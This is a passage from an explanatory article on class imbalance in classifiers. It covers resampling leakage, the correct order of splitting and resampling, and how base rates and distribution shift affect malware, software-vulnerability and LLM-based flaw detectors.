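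Of the 110 papers, 46 had resampled the whole dataset before splitting it, 41 stated that they had resampled only the training data, and 23 were unclear. Weighting the periods by their size gives the estimate of 37.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25.6% to 48.4%. This estimate counts the 23 unclear papers as correct on this point, so the true share could be higher. The papers that Intharah and colleagues couldn't obtain may also differ from the rest. There was no clear trend over time.

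Demircioğlu found a lower rate in radiomics, where 5 of 34 papers from 2023 likely contained the mistake. With so few papers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%.

Researchers who develop resampling methods seem to make the mistake less often. Of the 71 method studies described earlier, Intharah and colleagues found that 34 reported resampling only the training data, while just one appeared, from its numbers, to have resampled other data too. The other 36 did not specify which data they resampled. Santos and colleagues similarly found more mistakes in papers that treated imbalance as a side issue in solving another problem.

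Readers can sometimes detect the mistake from a paper's confusion matrix. If 10% of the original cases are positive but half of the test cases are, the researchers either resampled before splitting or rebalanced the test set separately.

### The correct order

The safe procedure is to treat resampling as part of training and repeat it every time a model is trained:

1. Set aside a test set with the natural class ratio.
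2. Divide the remaining data into folds, for example five, and hold one out for validation.
3. Using only the other four folds, fit any feature scaling and feature selection, and then resample.
4. Train the model on the resampled data and use it to score the untouched validation fold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every fold has served as the validation fold.
6. Use the validation scores to choose the model, the resampling method and its settings. Then fit any probability correction and choose the decision threshold.
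7. Repeat the chosen training steps on all the data outside the test set.
8. Apply the final model and threshold to the test set once.

The threshold comes from the validation folds because they have the natural class ratio and the model hasn't trained on them. A threshold that maximises F1 on balanced data would usually be too low for a rare class, and a model's scores on its own training cases are often too extreme. Choosing the threshold on the test set would make the final result too optimistic, because the threshold would partly fit chance features of those cases.

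A single test set is too small when the data contain very few positives. A fifth of the preterm-birth data, for example, would contain only seven or eight preterm births. Nested cross-validation solves this by using each part of the data as the test set in turn and repeating steps 2 to 7 on the rest. This takes more computing, but every positive contributes to the final estimate.

Splitting the data before resampling isn't enough if several records come from the same person. Two of the preterm-birth studies had cut each recording into segments, which can put parts of one recording in both training and test data. *Quantitative Evaluation of Patch Test Reactions Using a 3D Camera-Derived Features* (2026), a study of skin allergy tests, avoided this by keeping all of a patient's records on the same side of every split. It also used a software pipeline that automatically applied SMOTE only to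 the training folds.

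## When the field differs in more than the class ratio: malware and software flaws

Even with the natural class ratio and no leakage, a test set can give the wrong error rates if its cases differ from those in the field. Researchers have studied this most closely in malware and software-flaw detectors.

### Different negatives, not just more of them

Most datasets of software flaws are built from commits (recorded changes to a program) that fixed a security problem. The old version of the repaired function becomes a positive example, and the repaired version or other functions in the same commit become negatives. Such a dataset has far too few negatives, and they all come from code close to a flaw. A deployed detector scans the whole program, most of which no security fix has ever touched.

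Prior correction multiplies the odds of every case by the same factor. If the negatives themselves have changed, Bayes' rule adds a second factor. With *c* marking the curated data, and assuming that the positives are the same in both places,

$$\frac{\text{odds in the field}}{\text{odds in the curated data}}=\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_c/(1-\pi_c)}\cdot\frac{p_c(x\mid\text{negative})}{p(x\mid\text{negative})}$$

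The first factor is prior correction, and the second differs from case to case. If functions that parse user input make up 2% of the curated negatives but 20% of the negatives in the field, a developer needs to divide the odds for each such function by another ten, but can't know this without a sample from the field. If the curated data contain no negatives of some kind, no correction exists, because the classifier never learned what they look like. Unlike random undersampling, which thins out rare negatives, curation can remove common ones.

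### Android malware: separating ratio and time

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of both class ratio and time using a single collection of 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. The 10% is a compromise between estimates ranging from 6% in one company's telemetry to 16.3% in a large archive of apps.

One of their classifiers was Drebin, a linear support vector machine that uses features such as the permissions an app requests. They trained it with 10% or 90% malware and tested it at both ratios. In one set of tests, the training and test apps were a random mix from all five years. In another, the training apps came from 2014 and the test apps from 2015 to 2018.

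The paper reports F1, which mixes the two error rates with the test ratio:

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}+\pi}$$

The TPR and FPR are the same at both test ratios, so a classifier's two F1 scores give two equations that can be solved for the error rates in the last two columns. These rates are approximate because the F1 scores are rounded.

| Malware in training | Test apps | F1 at 10% malware | F1 at 90% malware | Malware found | Harmless apps flagged |
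|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Same years | 0.85 | 0.91 | 84% | 1.5% |
| 90% | Same years | 0.55 | 0.98 | 98% | 18% |
| 10% | Later years | 0.47 | 0.53 | 36% | 2% |
| 90% | Later years | 0.39 | 0.80 | 68% | 20% |

The test ratio accounts for the whole difference between 0.98 and 0.55 in the second row. The classifier makes the same errors in both tests, but the test with 10% malware has 81 times as many harmless apps per malicious app as the other test.

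Changing the training ratio trades missed malware against false alarms. Raising malware from 10% to 90% of the training data increases the share of malware detected from 84% to 98%, but also increases the share of harmless apps flagged from 1.5% to 18%.

With 10% malware in training, the share of malware found falls from 84% to 36% when the test apps are newer than the training apps, while the false positive rate hardly changes. New malware no longer resembles the malware of 2014, but most harmless apps still look harmless. The paper's raw counts give similar rates. Among roughly 200,000 later apps, Drebin raised 3,201 false alarms and missed 13,251 malicious apps, so it found about 34% of the malware and wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the harmless apps.

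How much of the fall in F1 from 0.98 to 0.47 is due to the ratio, and how much to time, depends on which is corrected first. Correcting the ratios first lowers F1 by 0.13, to 0.85, and correcting for time then lowers it by another 0.38. Correcting for time first lowers it by 0.18, to 0.80, and correcting the ratios then lowers it by another 0.33. The error rates don't have this problem, which is a good reason to report them.

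In the same experiment, Drebin's F1 at 10% malware was only 0.30 when the harmless apps and the malware came from different periods. Kan and colleagues explain that a classifier can then learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by checking for recently added Android functions. This helps in training but has nothing to do with whether an app is malware.

Even their most realistic test leaves out some hard cases. They counted an app as harmless if no antivirus program flagged it and as malware if at least four did. They excluded the apps in between, which make up about 9% of the archive, nearly as many as the malware in the test. A detector in an app store would have to classify these apps too. If it flagged a fifth of them, they would add about as many alarms as all the harmless apps together.

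### Fresh labels or a better ratio

Kan and colleagues also tuned the share of malware in the training data. They held out the last four months of the 2014 data, varied the share in the rest by discarding harmless apps, and kept the share that gave the best F1 over the held-out months. That share was 55% for Drebin and 20% for DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features.

Over the next four years, this raised Drebin's average monthly F1 only from 0.50 to 0.51, and DeepDrebin's from 0.49 to 0.53. Drebin found 2,842 more malicious apps but also raised 8,852 more false alarms, about three for each extra app. The researchers argue that retraining at a new ratio changes the shape of the decision boundary, which a new threshold can't do. But these results compare training ratios only with each other, not with a new threshold, so they don't show that the shape mattered.

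Labelling a few new apps helped much more. Each month the researchers picked the 1% of apps about which the classifier was least certain, labelled them and retrained. That took about 2,000 labels over four years and raised the average F1 to 0.63 for Drebin and 0.65 for DeepDrebin. Retraining on every new app raised the averages to 0.79 and 0.82 but required about 200,000 labels.

How fast a detector's performance declines depends on what it detects. The average F1 was 0.80 over 21 months of testing on Windows programs from 2017 and 2018, and 0.97 over ten weeks of testing on malicious PDF files. Tuning the training ratio raised F1 by 0.03 on the Windows programs and by 0.01 on the PDF files. Ten weeks may be too short for the PDF files to change much.

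### Software flaws and whole codebases

Early detectors of software flaws had high published scores. Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, retested several of them on real code. VulDeePecker's precision fell from a published 86.9% to 11.1% on real projects, and retraining on real code raised it only to 17.7%. The researchers found several causes. Up to 68% of the examples in existing datasets were duplicates, and the models had learned irrelevant features of those datasets. In the most realistic dataset, about 45% of the functions were vulnerable, and the ordinary functions surrounding each flaw were missing.

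*Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) put those surrounding functions back. (This is a different Chakraborty from the earlier study's.) Its dataset, Real-Vul, covers ten large projects, including Linux and Chromium. For each project, the researchers sorted the known vulnerable functions by the date of the fix and put the earliest 80% in the training set and the rest in the test set. They then took a snapshot of the whole codebase after each set's period and added every function that wasn't identical to a known vulnerable one.

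The test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, so 0.12% are positive. The others are labeled "uncertain" because some may contain undiscovered flaws. This is a problem at such a low base rate, because if one in a thousand of them had a flaw, the number of vulnerable functions in the test set would nearly double.

They tested four detectors. LineVul reads code as a sequence of tokens, while DeepWukong, ReVeal and IVDetect turn it into graphs. The table gives precision and recall.

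| Detector | Original test data | Real-Vul, original training | Real-Vul, natural training | Real-Vul, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 87% / 98% | 1% / 87% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 53% |
| LineVul | 96% / 84% | 1% / 90% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 99% |
| ReVeal | 29% / 59% | 10% / 80% | 2% / 10% | 31% / 45% |
| IVDetect | 39% / 63% | 2% / 84% | 2% / 1% | 8% / 32% |

LineVul had the largest fall in precision, 95 percentage points. (DeepWukong's original data were artificial programs, so for the second column the researchers retrained it on functions from real fixing commits.)

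The class ratio explains much of LineVul's fall in precision, but not all of it. The model's accuracy, precision and recall on the original data imply a false positive rate of 1% at most. At that rate, the drop to 0.12% positives would alone have cut precision from 96% to about 10%. On Real-Vul, however, LineVul raised 114,629 false alarms, a false positive rate of about 12.6%, and precision fell to 1%. Recall rose slightly, so the further loss came from the change in the negatives, whereas for Android malware the problem was the positives.

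Training on the natural distribution made two of the four detectors label everything negative. A threshold of 0.5 usually has this effect when only 0.6% of the training functions are vulnerable, and the result is weak evidence of what the models had learned. Balanced training restored some recall for all four. A lower threshold might have done the same, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

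The researchers also ran the tests in reverse, training on Real-Vul and testing on the older datasets. DeepWukong's recall rose from 53% to 89%. Recall doesn't depend on the class ratio, so the artificial flaws in DeepWukong's original test set must be easier to find than real ones.

### Does the LineVul result hold?

After balanced training, LineVul has a recall of 99%, a precision of 11% and an accuracy of 99%. The recall and precision imply about 1,099 flaws found and about 8,900 false alarms among 913,249 functions. Accuracy is still 99% because the false positive rate is just under 1%. On a balanced test set, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. Anyone who saw only that figure would expect one alarm in a hundred to be false, rather than about eight in nine.

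But the paper also gives this detector a ROC-AUC of 51.4%, barely better than guessing, and the two results can't both be right. A ROC curve never falls as the false positive rate rises, so if the true positive rate has reached 99% by a false positive rate of 1%, the area under the curve is at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%.

If the ROC-AUC is correct, the same reasoning shows that a recall of 99% requires a false positive rate of at least 48%, which limits precision to at most 0.25%. The detector is therefore either excellent or useless, depending on which figures are right. Chakraborty and colleagues remark that this model labelled a large proportion of functions as vulnerable. That fits the low ROC-AUC but not the other figures, which imply 10,000 alarms, only about 1% of the functions.

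The excellent result is open to doubt because the vulnerable functions in Real-Vul come from many years of old versions, while the others come from a single snapshot. A model could tell the two groups apart by age or formatting, as Drebin could when its two classes came from different periods.

The other rows are also hard to compare with LineVul's. ReVeal's accuracy, precision and recall after balanced training are consistent with each other only if about 6% of its test cases were positive, fifty times the 0.12% share in the full test set. At that lower share, its precision would be about 1%, not 31%. The detectors split code into different units, which may explain some of the difference in shares. The ranking of the four detectors depends on the individual rows, though the general finding that precision collapses on whole codebases would hold without any one of them.

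### Imbalance remedies on nine datasets of code

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, tested seven remedies on nine datasets with CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two networks pretrained on code. Besides copying, undersampling and a moved threshold, they tried these:

- Renaming variables in vulnerable functions, which creates new positives that still compile.
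- Mean false error loss, which averages the loss separately for each class and adds the two averages. This is a form of class weighting.
- Class-balanced loss, which also gives the rarer class more weight, though less than in proportion to its rarity.
- Focal loss, which gives less weight to cases that the network already classifies well.

They conclude that focal loss gives the best precision, mean false error and class-balanced loss give the best recall, copying gives the best F1, and undersampling does worst overall. The results for CodeBERT on QEMU, a computer emulator, show this pattern. The last row gives the results of flagging every function.

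| Treatment | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 41% | 0.49 |
| Copying | 62% | 49% | 0.55 |
| Undersampling | 61% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Variable renaming | 71% | 29% | 0.42 |
| Focal loss | 93% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Mean false error loss | 55% | 71% | 0.62 |
| Class-balanced loss | 55% | 76% | 0.64 |
| Flagging everything | 43% | 100% | 0.60 |

Most of these remedies trade precision against recall, as changing the decision threshold does. The F1 gains are also less impressive than they look, because flagging every example gives a higher F1 than most of the remedies. On the other two nearly balanced datasets, it gives a higher F1 than all of them.

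Mean false error loss raised recall the most, from 41% to 71%, but some of that gain may be due to chance. QEMU has only 1.35 negatives per positive, so using this loss is much like giving positives a weight of 1.35, which should shift the log-odds by about 0.3. One would expect a smaller gain from that shift. The researchers fixed a single random seed, so the results don't show how much recall varies between training runs.

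Chance matters even more on the six imbalanced datasets. Four of the test sets contain only five to nine vulnerable functions, so finding one more raises recall by 11 to 20 percentage points. Copying gave the best F1, or tied for it, in only 6 of the 16 combinations of network and dataset tested. Networks trained on undersampled data often found no vulnerable functions, but they had very little data to learn from. For example, the VLC media player has 43 known vulnerable functions, so a balanced training set has about 70 functions in total.

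Guo and colleagues also traced some misses to the composition of the data. In Pidgin, a chat program, one flaw in the test set was of a type that didn't occur in the training or validation data, so copying the training flaws couldn't add examples of it. CodeBERT missed this flaw without any remedy and with several of them.

### Changing the ratio and the projects one at a time

In the more recent *VulDec*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) varied only the training data. They trained CodeBERT on functions from real projects and always validated it on data in which 3% of functions were vulnerable. The last column is calculated from precision, recall and the 3% ratio.

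| Vulnerable share in training | Precision | Recall | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (natural) | 46% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 3%, class weights | 53% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 17% | 34% | 5% |
| 20%, class weights | 17% | 42% | 6% |
| 30% | 13% | 43% | 9% |
| 50% | 7% | 71% | 29% |

The balanced model would have a precision of 71% on a balanced test set, ten times its precision here. CodeBERT had its best F1 with 20% positives and class weights, but two larger models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, had theirs with full balance. The comparison doesn't include a moved threshold, and the error rates in the table look much like points on a single ROC curve.

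The researchers then changed the projects but kept the share of vulnerable functions at 3%. Their best detector, PLBART, found 44% of the flaws in new functions from projects it had trained on, but 28% in projects it had never seen. It wrongly flagged about the same share of safe functions in both tests (an implied 5% to 6%), so precision fell from 18% to 14% because it found fewer of the flaws.

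The second test also used code that a program had reconstructed from compiled files, which made it harder to read. The detector did no better on the original source code, so the reconstruction didn't cause the fall. The size of the fall is less certain, because the unseen projects supplied little more than a thousand functions, and only 3% of them, about 30 to 40, had flaws. With so few, the recall of 28% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

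A 3% base rate is also high for software. Guo and colleagues give the example of one vulnerable function in 500 for code written by experienced programmers. At that rate, PLBART's precision on familiar projects would be about 1.4%.

### Language models and coding agents

Large language models have replaced these detectors in much current work, but they still have difficulty judging functions one at a time. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, a 2026 benchmark study, found false positive rates from 15% to 46% for every general-purpose frontier model it tested. A model specialised for security had the lowest rate, 9.7%, and a precision of 90% on the benchmark. If one function in 500 were vulnerable, its precision would drop to about 1.7%. The precision of a general-purpose model with a 15% false positive rate would be only 1.3%, even if it found every flaw.

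*Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) added negatives from functions that developers had left unchanged. Its test set had 1,019 vulnerable functions and 5,032 others. The best F1 was 0.46, from UniXcoder, a pretrained code model, compared with 0.29 for flagging every function. High precision is still much easier to reach on this test set, where 17% of functions are vulnerable, than on a real codebase.

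Coding agents, by contrast, can search a whole project, follow data between functions and report only what passes that check. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran two of these agents, along with traditional analysers and specialised tools built on language models, on current versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects. They looked for one type of flaw in each project.

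| Agent | Warnings, C and C++ | False | Warnings, Java | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 22 | 9% | 22 | 32% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 74% | 77 | 82% |

Codex's precision was 91% on C and C++ code at the natural base rate. The nine C and C++ projects have about nine million lines, or 300,000 functions if a function averages 30 lines. Codex raised two false alarms in all of that code. A model that judged functions one at a time with a false positive rate of 15% would raise about 45,000 false alarms.

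The researchers also used Codex to judge which warnings were correct, including its own. They checked 621 of these verdicts by hand and agreed with 94% of them. They sampled up to five warnings of each verdict per tool and project, and Codex never produced more than that, so the check should have covered all of its own warnings. But with only 44 warnings, the rates for the two languages could easily differ by chance.

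Li and colleagues attribute Claude Code's higher rate of false reports to its tendency to report suspicious code before confirming that data could flow through it in a harmful way. Most of the specialised tools did worse than either agent. More than 80% of their warnings were false, and giving them a newer language model didn't solve the problem.

The mix of projects a tool scans affects how many false alarms it raises. CodeQL, a traditional tool that searches code with predefined queries, produced 6,345 warnings on the multimedia project gpac and at most a few hundred on any other C or C++ project. Of the gpac warnings, 4,827 came from one coding convention. Certain gpac functions always return a valid result under the project's rules, so its programmers don't check for a missing one, and CodeQL flagged each unchecked call. A false positive rate measured on other projects could not have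 predicted this.

Nobody knows how many flaws the 24 projects contain, so the researchers measured recall separately, on 265 known flaws. Codex found 62% of them and Claude Code 72%. The models may have read about some of these flaws in training, since they were already public. This is less likely for the warnings on current projects, because 21 of the 24 code versions are newer than the models' training data. Providing a list of the functions that allocate and release memory in each project raised recall on memory leaks from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code. Changing the class ratio could not have supplied this information, which came from the projects themselves.
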